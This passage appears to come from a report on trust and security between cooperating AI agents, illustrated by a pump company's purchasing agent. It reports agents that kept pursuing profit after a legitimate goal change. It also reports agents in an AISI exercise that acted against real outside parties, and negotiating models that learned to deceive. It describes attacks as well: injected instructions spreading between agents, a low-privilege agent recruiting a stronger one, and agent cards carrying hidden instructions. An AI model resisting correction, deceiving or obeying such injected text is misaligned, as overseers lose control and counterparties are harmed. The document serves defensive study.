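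Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also be harder to correct. In one of their tests, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Although the change was legitimate, Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The pump company needs its agent to withstand a supplier's complaints but still follow rule changes from the finance department. It can make that easier by putting new rules in the system prompt and starting a new session, so that the agent doesn't have a day's work under the old rules to imitate.

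## Why agents with verified identities can still harm each other

An agent's context also contains messages from its counterparts, the other agents it exchanges messages or work with. The purchasing agent's counterparts include the valve supplier's agent, whose false dispatch report has already cost the pump company 4,200 euros.

Before relying on the supplier's agent, the pump company needs to know who the agent is, what it may ask for, whether its owner still controls it, whether it is competent, and whose interests it serves. Identity controls establish who the agent is and part of what it may ask for.

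| Question about the supplier's agent | What identity controls establish | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | Its credentials belong to the supplier | Little, while the supplier keeps its keys safe |
| What may it ask for? | The systems and actions its access token covers | A permitted request serves a purpose nobody approved |
| Does its owner still control it? | Nothing | An attacker's text directs it while its credentials stay valid |
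| Is it competent? | Nothing | It misreads the stock records |
| Whose interests does it serve? | Nothing | It reports dispatch early so that the supplier gets paid sooner |

A token limits what an agent can do, but not why it does it. If the supplier's agent is allowed to ask about orders, it can ask about next week's delivery, but also ask a hundred questions designed to work out how few valves the pump company has left, which would help the supplier raise its price.

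The pump company's log would look the same whether the agent was hijacked, mistaken or serving the supplier, because in each case it would send the same false report with the same valid credentials.

### An Agent2Agent exchange, step by step

Suppose the purchasing agent asks the supplier's agent about the valves over Agent2Agent (A2A):

1. The purchasing agent's software downloads the supplier's agent card from a fixed address on the supplier's website. The card lists the agent's name, its skills, the address for requests and, optionally, the login methods it accepts.
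2. The software puts the card's text into the model's context, and the model decides whether this agent suits the task.
3. The software logs in by a method the card lists, such as OAuth.
4. The purchasing agent sends a message asking how many valves have left the warehouse. The supplier's agent either replies at once or opens a task, which has an identifier and a status such as "working".
5. If the supplier's agent needs more information or a new authorisation, it pauses the task and asks.
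6. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it is completed, the supplier's agent returns the result as an artifact, in this case a dispatch note.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the purchasing agent gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the internal workings of the supplier's agent. A status of "completed" therefore means that the supplier's agent considers the task finished, not that anyone looked in the warehouse.

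### Optional safeguards and unproved claims

The first stable version of A2A, 1.0, dates from March 2026. Its agent card has 14 fields, eight of them compulsory. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that the compulsory fields include the agent's name, description and skills, while the organisation behind the agent, its login methods and its signatures are optional. The publisher writes the whole card. Ghumare adds that the protocol gives skills no fixed meaning. A skill is a name with a description, tags and examples, so a model usually has to guess whether "order tracking" covers what the pump company needs.

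Signed cards are the main security change in the current specification. Version 0.3 added the signature field in July 2025, and version 1.0 settled how to produce and check a signature. The publisher signs the card's contents with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. A reader who checks the signature with the right key can therefore reject a copy of a supplier's card in which an attacker has changed only the address that receives requests.

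The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare writes more cautiously on the foundation's own website that a signature shows the card is intact, and that the reader must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation that holds the key. Signing one's own cards and checking other people's are also both optional. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes these as separate settings that are both off by default.

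Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed agent card can still exaggerate the agent's abilities, use invented performance figures to raise its ranking, or contain instructions aimed at the model reading it. Such an injection takes effect before the two agents exchange any messages. The researchers checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public agent cards, about nine per million. Using public cards to find strangers' agents therefore seems rare so far, although the count misses companies that connect their agents through private registries or direct configuration.

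More safeguards would not remove every weakness. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, converted the version 1.0 specification into a formal model of the states an exchange can pass through. They then looked for attacks by a party that obeys every rule and has every optional safeguard switched on. They found 11 weaknesses, including these:

- **Shared conversations.** A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, but no rule ties that identifier to the client that started the conversation. Another authenticated customer of the supplier who obtained the pump company's identifier could read the accumulated history or add tasks to it.
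- **Lost identities.** A2A doesn't carry the original requester's identity along a chain of agents, so a dishonest agent in the middle can collect credentials that it was supposed to pass on.
- **Unproved skills.** An agent can advertise a skill it doesn't have, receive confidential data along with the task and return an invented result without causing a protocol error.

The specification partly addresses the problem with credentials. Ghumare explains that a credential needed mid-task should travel by a separate channel, because every agent in a chain can read credentials passed in messages.

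Lotfi and colleagues studied the specification without attacking any company's agents, so their work shows what the rules allow but not how often anyone exploits the gaps. Expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of what their method flagged (a precision of 73.3 per cent). A careful developer can close some of the gaps in their own software. The researchers reported the shared-conversation and lost-identity weaknesses to the protocol's maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification.

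### When another agent makes the request

Even if the purchasing agent knows who is asking, its model still has to decide whether to comply. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested whether models refuse a harmful request less often when it comes from another agent. In July 2025 they gave 18 models command-line access to a computer and tried to make them install malicious software.

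| Source of the request | Models that ran the command, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| A user's message | 17 |
| Hidden text in a document the agent retrieved | 15 |
| Another agent | 18 |

The researchers conclude that models trust their peers and skip safety checks that they apply to people. The evidence for this is weaker than the figure of 18 out of 18 suggests, because 15 of the models failed in all three conditions. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused the command from a user or a document but ran it for another agent. A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the command once in up to 18 attempts, so the table doesn't show how often each model failed.

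The agents also had different jobs. The one that received the peer's request only executed what other agents sent it, so it may have obeyed because of its role rather than out of trust in a fellow agent. When the researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only for testing network connections, the peer's request failed every time, while the attacks through users and documents still worked. The receiving agent extracted the network address from the request and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, the peer's request succeeded on all three models again.

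All 18 models date from between November 2024 and July 2025, and providers have since trained newer ones to resist injection much better. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models in spring 2026 by having a compromised agent ask others directly to adopt its instructions, with up to three attempts per agent. The attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time against agents running on Minimax-M2.5 but 31 per cent of the time against those on Kimi-K2.5, so some newer models often refuse a peer. The test didn't include the same request from a person, or any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show whether the most resistant models of late 2026 still give peers special treatment.

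Most research on agent security concerns agents working alone. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) examined 22 attack studies with public code or data and found that the studies mainly tested single agents. The researchers caution that other studies may fill some of the gaps.

### A weak agent that recruited a stronger one

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni showed that attackers can turn agents inside one organisation against it in a similar way. Aaron Costello, then its head of security research, tested Now Assist, a set of agents from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle support requests. One agent could read and categorise support tickets, and another could read, create and change records.

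Costello created a user account with few rights and used it to submit a ticket containing an injected instruction. An administrator then asked the first agent to process the ticket. That agent could not carry out the instruction, but the platform found the second agent, which could. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the one Costello's account could read. In other tests, agents gave an attacker's account administrator rights or sent data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

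Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever starts the interaction, in this case the administrator. The agents could work together because, by default, the underlying model supported the discovery of other agents, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each published agent was discoverable. An administrator could therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without deciding to.

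According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The reply is accurate, since the agents cooperated as designed and customers can change the settings. But customers must find out for themselves that the agent most exposed to outsiders' text can use the tools of every other agent in its team. AppOmni sells software that monitors such agents, so it has an interest in the finding. Costello's tests were a demonstration, and AppOmni reports no victims.

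The pump company could make the same mistake. It might reduce its risk by having one agent read invoices and another make payments, then lose that protection by letting the first ask the second for help. Each agent would have its own identity and narrow permissions, and the payment log would correctly record a request from the invoice agent.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

An injected instruction can also include a command to pass it on to other agents. Suppose each affected agent sends it to five others, and 30 per cent of those adopt it. On average, each affected agent then spreads it to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 more, so one affected agent leads to 2.25 new ones in the second round and about 58 in the tenth. If only 15 per cent adopted it, each would spread it to 0.75 more, and the outbreak would stop after affecting about four agents on average, including the first.

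The number of contacts an agent has matters as much as the adoption rate. At the 30 per cent rate, an agent that deals with two others would produce 0.6 new cases, while one that runs a marketplace for 500 companies would produce 150. An outbreak could therefore depend on a few well-connected agents.

*Prompt Infection* demonstrated this kind of spread in 2024. As Lotfi and Karim describe it, a malicious instruction copied itself from agent to agent, even when the agents didn't share all their messages. The study used an experimental system, so it didn't show that the spread would work on software people actually use.

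Zhang and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's email, on an isolated network with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the instruction survived a restart, took effect and reached other agents. Of 2,250 trials, 63 per cent succeeded, ranging from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for Minimax-M2.5.

The researchers also followed chains of up to five agents. The chains averaged more than four agents when each agent passed on a link or a packaged extension. The average fell to three when each agent had to reproduce the instruction in its own text, because the wording became vaguer and less commanding with each repetition.

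If each agent has five contacts, the success rates imply that each affected agent would affect between 2.0 and 4.2 others. Zhang and colleagues projected that in a population of 40,000 agents, at least 95 per cent would be affected if owners cleaned 5 per cent of the affected agents in each round. If owners cleaned half of them, between 37 and 58 per cent would still be affected. These model calculations assume that every agent has five contacts, a figure nobody measured. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because ordinary messages would dilute the instruction, people might notice it, and some owners change the default settings.

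In their tests, authentication didn't help, because the instruction arrived in a session that the agent had already accepted. Preventing agents from running the harmful commands stopped the damage, but the instruction still spread in 70 per cent of trials, so an agent that showed no damage could still pass it on. Confining each agent's tools to a sandbox reduced the spread to zero. Yet of 36 configuration files that users had published, 29 required authentication and none used a sandbox. People who publish their files may not be typical, but most of these users had tried to secure their agents with a measure that doesn't stop this attack.

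### Failures that need no attacker

Agents can also harm one another even when each works as its owner intended. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems governed by one organisation from those in which several organisations share agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. Costello's two agents belonged to one company. The pump company and its suppliers are at best under shared rules. Reid and colleagues point out that misaligned incentives produce new failures in such systems, some of which no single organisation can control.

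One such failure is false consensus, in which agents make the same error and appear to confirm one another. Suppose the pump company asks three agents whether an invoice is genuine, and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on one invoice in 8,000. But if 4 per cent of invoices misled all three, perhaps because the agents run on the same model, they would agree on the wrong answer for at least one invoice in 25, even though each agent's error rate was still 5 per cent.

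The evidence that models share errors comes from laboratory tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Agents can also copy errors from each other, as the experiments on inherited drift showed. In an A2A exchange, the pump company can't see which model a counterpart uses, so it may not know that three opinions from three companies come from the same model.

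Ambiguous terms can cause disputes even when both agents report accurately. The supplier's agent might log an order as "delivered" when the haulier collects it, while the pump company uses the word for goods that have reached its own warehouse. Both logs would be correct, but the companies would disagree about whether payment was due. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that A2A leaves the legal relationship between organisations outside the protocol. A request carries a message and credentials, but not the rules under which the requesting agent acts. This argument is theoretical, based on the protocol's design, and doesn't show how often such disputes arise.

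Agents that misunderstand each other can also waste resources without making a wrong payment. A2A doesn't limit how often an agent can pause a task to ask for more information, so two agents could keep asking each other for clarification. Lotfi and Karim warn that such loops can use up a shared budget. Their paper reports no experiments, so this risk is also theoretical, but a limit on the number of turns would be an easy precaution.

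In bargaining, the supplier's agent may mislead the purchasing agent because its job is to get a good price. It could falsely claim that another customer has offered 23 euros per valve. If the pump company then paid 23 euros instead of 21, an order for 200 valves would cost 400 euros more. The evidence for this kind of deception comes from laboratory experiments, some of them old. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks to negotiate over a set of objects. Without being trained to deceive, some learned to feign interest in an object that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. This result shows that an incentive to bargain well can produce deception, but company agents built on current language models are trained differently, so it doesn't show how common deception is in real purchasing.

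Several suppliers' agents might also keep prices high together. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour, without implying intent. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate, and small changes to the wording of their prompts affected how far above that level the prices were. This evidence also comes from the laboratory, and a simulated market with a few sellers leaves out new competitors and buyers who walk away.

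If two valve suppliers' agents both settled on 24 euros instead of 21, the pump company would pay 600 euros more for each order of 200. Its purchasing agent could compare the quotes correctly, choose the cheaper one and stay within every limit. The company's own records would contain similar prices from two verified suppliers, as they would under healthy competition, so detecting the pattern would probably require data from many buyers or from the suppliers themselves.

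## Ways to establish trust between agents, and what each leaves unproved

The pump company has to rely on some of what its suppliers' agents report, so it must decide what evidence to accept. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares the options that agent protocols offer and sorts them into six bases of trust.

| Basis | What the other agent presents | Who checks it | What it establishes | How it fails |
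|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential that a third party has signed, such as an auditor's certificate | Whoever relies on it, using the issuer's public key | The issuer vouched for the agent | The issuer was careless or slow to withdraw it |
| Claim | Its own description, such as an A2A agent card | Nobody | What the publisher wants others to believe | The description is false |
| Proof | Signed logs, attested software or a mathematical proof | Anyone with the right keys or software | A computation or action matched its specification | The specification was wrong, or the log omits awkward actions |
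| Stake | Money it forfeits for breaking the rules | An arbiter or an automatic rule | Cheating has a price | The gain exceeds the price, or nobody notices |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier dealings | The platform or registry that collects them | How the agent behaved before | The ratings are fake, or the agent has changed |
| Constraint | Nothing | Software that enforces limits | Some harms are impossible, whatever the agent does | The harm falls within the limits |

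A brief is stronger than a claim because an attacker who hijacks a supplier's agent can make it send false claims but can't make it forge an auditor's signature on a credential. But the credential may cover the wrong subject. For example, an audit of the valve factory's quality is weak evidence that its stock records are accurate.

A2A relies mainly on what agents say about themselves and on limits to what they can do, and it uses ordinary logins as credentials. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google, PayPal and others introduced in 2025, adds a signed mandate to each purchase. The mandate can record the spending cap, the contents of the basket and whether a person was present. It shows that someone authorised the purchase but not that the agent chose sensibly.

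Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough and that agents should have to provide stronger evidence as the possible harm grows. An agent that only reads public data could rely on claims, while one that makes large payments would need proofs and a substantial bond. They compared designs without running experiments, so their work does not show how often each basis fails in practice.

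### Delegation that can only narrow

Suppose the head of purchasing wants new seals for the pumps, and three agents share the work:

1. The head of purchasing signs a grant that lets the purchasing agent buy parts and arrange their delivery, for up to 10,000 euros, until Friday.
2. The purchasing agent signs a grant that lets another company's sourcing agent buy seals and arrange their delivery, for up to 2,000 euros, until Thursday.
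3. The sourcing agent signs a grant that lets a freight agent book the delivery, for up to 500 euros, until Wednesday.

The freight agent sends all three grants with its booking. The haulier checks that the recipient of each grant signed the next one, that every grant covers the booking and that none has expired. The spending limit is 500 euros, the smallest of the three limits in the chain (10,000, 2,000 and 500). The freight agent can't raise its limit without the sourcing agent's signing key. If the sourcing agent signed a grant for 3,000 euros, the haulier would refuse the booking because the grant exceeded the sourcing agent's own limit of 2,000. The haulier can make these checks without contacting the pump company, provided it has the right public keys.

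*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting the chain earlier, with the developer, who signs the widest set of permissions an agent may ever have. The operator can only reduce that set, so a mistake in a later policy can't give the agent more than the developer allowed. The paper describes a design and leaves performance tests to later work.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to more than money. When one agent calls another, the second works under the stricter of their two security profiles, with a reduced budget and only the tools that both may use. Otherwise an agent could escape a restriction by passing the task to a less restricted agent. In its designers' own tests, the system intervened in 94.8 per cent of events that broke policy and completed 86.9 per cent of tasks. About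 one violation in 20 therefore got past it, even though the designers had written the rules themselves.

Narrowing each grant doesn't limit the total of all grants. The sourcing agent, whose own limit is 2,000 euros, could sign 500-euro grants to ten freight agents, which together could spend 5,000. To prevent this, someone has to subtract every purchase from the original budget, which is difficult when the purchases happen at different companies.

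A signed grant can also remain valid after the decision behind it has changed. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend 20,000 dollars, then corrects the limit to 10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again just before committing would have prevented this. Short expiry times also help, but they work poorly for agents that run for weeks.

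Like an access token, a chain of grants doesn't prove that there was a good reason for the task, even when the chain is current and correctly narrowed. A hijacked sourcing agent could sign a valid grant for a delivery that nobody needed.

### Evidence of what an agent runs

Attestation is evidence of which software a computer is running. It usually depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. If the supplier ran its agent in one, the pump company could check it as follows:

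1. As the agent's software loads, the processor computes a hash of it.
2. The pump company sends a random number.
3. The processor signs the hash and the number with a key that its manufacturer can vouch for.
4. The pump company checks the signature, confirms that the number is its own, which rules out an old reply, and compares the hash with that of a version it accepts.

A matching hash is useful only if someone has examined that version. The supplier may not want to show its software to a customer, so the pump company would probably depend on an auditor's brief. Hu and Rong also warn of flaws in the hardware and its supply chain.

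Zou and colleagues propose giving each agent an identity card that binds it to its developer, its code package, its operator and the setting in which it runs. Each of the four has a separate signature, so an attacker who takes over the operator's servers can't pass off different code as the developer's. None of these signatures covers the model that a provider serves. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, recommends that an identity also cover the model or software version.

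Adding the model's name would not prove which model the agent uses. A supplier's agent typically runs on the supplier's servers and calls a model on a provider's servers. Attestation of the supplier's servers can show that the software requests a particular model, but the provider may have changed which model that name refers to. The provider would also have to attest its own servers, including the model's weights. None of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they reach is the one the provider evaluated. The pump company also can't run its own drift tests on the supplier's model, because it can only talk to the agent.

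Even if the provider did attest the weights, an email could hijack the agent a minute later, and the next attestation would still pass because the weights would not have changed.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a computation followed a stated procedure, without revealing the data or relying on special hardware. Such proofs take a lot of computation to produce, and they share attestation's main limit. As Hu and Rong point out, an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy.

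### Records that others can recompute

Publishing enough data for others to repeat the calculation is an alternative to trusting whoever keeps a record. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026, current version from June) describes such a protocol. Kroehl works for MolTrust, which built the system.

In its simplest use, the system checks an agent's proposed action against the agent's signed mandate, which might allow orders only between 8:00 and 20:00, with at most 20 an hour. The system then signs a verdict, which anyone with the same mandate and request can verify by applying the rules again.

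Kroehl's harder problem concerns closed groups, such as a marketplace that decides whose agents may enter. Members who distrust the marketplace's owner want to know whether it follows its published admission rules. In Kroehl's protocol, the system publishes data about the members and stores a hash of the data on several blockchains, so that later alterations would show. Anyone with access to the data can then calculate whether five conditions hold:

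1. At least 31 days have passed since publication, without a valid veto.
2. At least 101 members have passed a test for fake identities.
3. These members fall into at least four independent clusters.
4. No member has more than 10 per cent of the voting weight.
5. No cluster has more than 33 per cent.

The calculation groups members by how far their endorsers overlap and ignores what members say about their own independence. Overlap is the number of endorsers two members share divided by the number that endorse either. Two members with ten endorsers each, nine of them shared, have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. That exceeds the 0.8 threshold, so they count as one cluster. A forger could try to defeat this by giving each false member different endorsers. Other filters are meant to catch that, but Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested them against a large attack.

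Kroehl presents the result as a check on how the owner uses its power, but the five conditions describe the membership as a whole, so they can't show whether the owner treated one applicant fairly. An outsider could check this only by recomputing the verdict on that applicant from the rules and the data.

The protocol is also at an early stage. One organisation runs the registry, which held only dozens of agents, and the network-wide scheme was not yet in force. The paper shows the five-condition calculation running with looser test settings of 11 members and three clusters. In the first phase, only parties with a data-processing contract may see the members' data, which limits "anyone" to a small group for now.

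### Three valid checks and a false stock figure

Suppose the pump company asks a supplier whether it has 200 valves in stock. The supplier's head of sales has authorised a sales agent to commit stock worth up to 10,000 euros, and the sales agent has authorised a stock agent to reserve up to 5,000 euros' worth for this order. The valves cost 4,200 euros, so the chain of grants is valid.

Attestation shows that the stock agent runs the version an auditor examined, and the model's provider confirms the weights. The agent reports 200 valves in stock. The supplier publishes the query and a signed copy of the stock data, and the pump company runs the query on that copy and also gets 200.

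The warehouse holds 80 valves. A shipment of 120 left last week and nobody recorded it. The pump company turns down another supplier's offer, and its assembly line later stops for lack of valves.

Every check worked as designed. The error came earlier, when a person failed to update the database, and a lie typed into the database would also have passed. Similarly, Reid and colleagues note that signing a log does not prove that a logged action happened, but it does commit the signer to the record's accuracy. This is useful because the supplier can't later deny giving the figure.

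Better evidence would have to come from someone who can see the valves and doesn't use the supplier's database, such as a haulier who counts them at collection. The haulier could also miscount, but the entry missing from that database would not affect the count.

### Reputation, and who should pay for failure

The supplier's past accuracy might warn the pump company about such errors. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would let agents that have never met consult each other's history. It has one registry for identities, one for ratings and one for checks by third parties. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the blockchain holds only links and hashes, while the ratings are stored elsewhere. A reader can therefore detect an altered rating but not a dishonest one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites research that found many early registrations but little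 activity behind them.

An agent with bad ratings can return under a new name, which Hu and Rong call whitewashing. One operator can also create many identities that praise each other, in what is known as a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 90 agents per person. Many of these agents may be harmless, but a rating system that counted each as an independent rater would be easy to fool.

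A fraudster could also buy an ERC-8004 identity with years of good ratings, because these identities are typically tradable tokens.

A reputation score can also be slow to reflect a change of model. A common way to score an agent with r good and s bad outcomes is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). Suppose a supplier's agent has given 990 accurate reports and 10 inaccurate ones, so it scores 98.9 per cent. Its provider then replaces the model, and 10 of the next 50 reports are wrong. The score falls only to 98.0 per cent, though the agent would get 79 per cent on the new model's reports alone. Hu and Rong recommend giving old ratings less weight and putting an agent back on probation after a major update or a change of owner, but the pump company can do that only if it learns of the change.

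An agent can also behave well on small orders and cheat on a large one, so a good record is not enough reason to remove a payment limit. Reid and colleagues report that language models add bias when they summarise ratings, by giving praise more weight than criticism.

Stakes are meant to deter cheating that ratings would not reveal. If a cheat keeps a gain G and the victim detects the cheating with probability p, a bond B deters a purely self-interested cheat only when pB > G. For a false dispatch report worth 4,200 euros that the pump company detects a quarter of the time, the bond must exceed 16,800 euros. Bonds of that size favour rich suppliers. The penalty also comes after the harm, and it doesn't stop an attacker who wants to cause damage at any price.

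The supplier has to put up the bond, because an agent has nothing of its own to lose. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, whose identities are transient. Hu and Rong suggest that repeated penalties would teach agents to act more safely, but a model doesn't learn from a forfeited bond unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions. The owner can do both, or withdraw the agent. Ratings should follow the owner for the same reason. When an operator registers a new agent, MolTrust's registry carries over the operator's violations, although this works only if the operator can't easily register under a new identity.

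### Who can apply the controls

Someone has to run bonds and ratings, and no supplier will accept the pump company as the judge of its own disputes. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who can apply controls | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The deployer, over every agent | Tests of whole systems, readable reasoning in future models, and shared data on failures |
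| Several organisations under agreed rules | Each deployer over its own agents, and the platform or the parties to the agreement over what passes between them | Compatible standards, and places to test several companies' agents together |
| Open environments | Each deployer over its own agents, and volunteers over whatever standards they share | Trusted identities, reliable ratings, emergency stops, and monitoring of the whole population |

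Within one organisation, the deployer can require agents to exchange information through fixed forms instead of free text. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an assistant passes on a travel request without a departure airport, and the booking agent guesses the wrong one. An empty airport field on a form would have prompted the booking agent to ask. The deployer can also make sure that shutting down one agent shuts down every agent it started. But the deployer still lacks good tests for the whole system, because the possible states multiply with each added agent and the same starting point can lead to different results. Public databases of failures don't help much, because they mostly contain those that caused visible harm, and companies don't disclose the ones they catch.

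The pump company and its regular suppliers could reach the second tier by agreeing on rules that define "delivered", require both agents to confirm the terms before a deal binds, and allow a day to cancel. A shared log would let them trace a dispute across both companies. But neither company could test the combined system alone, because it can't see how the other's agent works, and price collusion and deceptive bargaining appear only when agents with different goals interact. Reid and colleagues call for a standing test environment that companies could enter with their own agents. Identity systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Google may also prove incompatible, and no institution has taken responsibility for connecting them.

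In open environments, the pump company controls only its own agent, but it can cap its dealings with any stranger and treat every message as potentially hostile. Standards for decentralised identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt largely solved it by issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could do the same for agents, but no such body has begun. Withdrawing a credential is also hard when no central office knows who relies on it.

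No deployed rating system both resists fake identities and corrects for the bias towards praise. If a failure spread through several registries and marketplaces, no operator could stop it alone, and it is unclear whether an operator that tried would be legally protected. No one can detect early on that a few agents are gaining disproportionate power, or keep agents' messages readable as the agents develop their own shorthand.

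Reid and colleagues describe the tier as the result of an organisation's own decisions, but they warn that it can change without any such decision. If a supplier replaces the clerk who answers the pump company's emails with an agent, the company's purchasing agent is then dealing with another agent, although nobody at the pump company chose this.

### Trust nobody, or build institutions

The official summary of the report by Reid and colleagues describes two opposite approaches for open environments. A company can trust nobody and restrict its agents so tightly that a dishonest counterpart can do little harm. Or it can let capable agents deal with others that follow the same voluntary standards, using shared registries and ratings.

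The argument for limiting what agents can do is that good behaviour is easy to fake. An adversary can cooperate until it gains by cheating, and language models are poor at noticing. Reid and colleagues cite a result from a version of Werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest, where the deceivers won 70 per cent of games. In another experiment they cite, a single persuasive hostile agent lowered the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points. A payment limit works the same way against a liar as against an honest agent that makes mistakes. Companies seem to prefer such limits for now. When Reid and colleagues consulted businesses in mid-2026, they found that agents dealing with outsiders mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits.

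One objection is that few transactions are constrained enough to need no trust. The pump company can refuse to pay before delivery, but if it turns down another offer, it is still relying on a promise of 200 valves. If they don't arrive, its assembly line could stop, and a limit on payments can't prevent that. People handle such promises with contracts, courts and credit records, which agents could use too. But a company that restrains only its own agents loses out to companies that don't restrain theirs. Reid and colleagues point to older research on shared resources, which found that people can sustain them with monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated penalties.

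The second course is weak because these institutions barely exist for agents, and those that do can be corrupted. The ratings would rely on agents' own reports, so a group of agents could distort the ratings. Kroehl's protocol addresses the related worry that whoever runs a shared space will abuse that role.

Designers can combine the two approaches. Hu and Rong advise them to start by trusting nothing and add only the assumptions a task requires. Card payments already work roughly this way. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a cardholder authorise an agent to buy things, and the shop and both banks can see that an agent made the purchase. The transaction limits hold only because the card network, a shared institution, enforces them.

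The pump company's choice depends on whether it can check the important fact before it loses anything. With a stranger, it can wait to pay until its own staff have counted the goods. With the valve supplier, it can sign a contract that makes the supplier, not its agent, liable for false stock figures. If the supplier still wants its money at dispatch, the company can pay when the haulier confirms the count, because the haulier has less to gain from a false report.

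## Who approves, supervises and answers for agents

A contract can make the valve supplier pay for a false stock figure, but people at the pump company still have to decide what their own agent may do, check its work and answer for its mistakes. Companies already assess the risks of a new system before approving it, test it, have staff review its decisions, and hold somebody responsible when it fails, but agents make all four harder.

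### Approving activities that nobody can list

Conventional risk approval starts from a complete list of what a system will do. The pump company's risk committee could assess "pay invoices up to 5,000 euros" because everyone knew what it meant, but it could not have assessed "accept an invoice without a delivery record because the supplier is usually reliable", which nobody had planned. Reid and colleagues argue that no assessor can list everything a broadly defined agent may do. They write that many agents never get beyond trials because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise.

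Companies usually respond by cutting the agent's tools until its remaining activities can be listed. Like a monitor's fixed rules, this suits the purchasing agent better than a general assistant. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead submit a plan for each task, so that a person approves each plan rather than the agent itself. They also suggest that the company could treat the agent like an apprentice and judge it on evidence that builds up over time. Unlike an apprentice, the agent would need a new record whenever the provider replaced the model, and a person would still have to answer for its mistakes.

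An approval can also become outdated as models improve. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and has found no resulting harm.

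AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the providers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it had thought models trained to behave well wouldn't need such instructions.

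### Testing agents together

AISI ran its agents separately, but one left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Testing any single run would have missed this. Reid and colleagues point out that agents that pass their own tests can still fail together, often only after many rounds of interaction. Testers therefore have to assemble the whole system as the company will deploy it.

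They recommend starting in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as confidence grows. Testers should also break the connections on purpose, for example by delaying replies or returning contradictory results. Suppose the pump company's supplier register goes offline during a payment run. The payment agent might wait, or it might use an account number from another agent's message. Neither agent's own tests would reveal the problem if the register always worked during testing.

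Long tests produce more text than people can read, so testers often use a language model to judge the results. If the judge makes the same kinds of errors as the agents, it will approve their mistakes. If a developer also trains the agents on the judge's scores, the agents can learn what the judge overlooks. The pump company could check its judge by including cases for which a clerk has already established the correct outcome.

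When agents belong to different companies, no company can assemble the whole system alone. In 2025 SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies peace and security, found no framework that required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents interact with one another's. It named the UN's telecommunications agency, the international network of AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum as possible coordinators of shared tests.

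### Twenty hours of review a day

Suppose the pump company adds agents for quotes, orders and customer enquiries, and its agents now take 4,000 actions a day. Its rules send 5 per cent of these to a person, who needs six minutes to check each one:

4,000 × 0.05 × 6 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours

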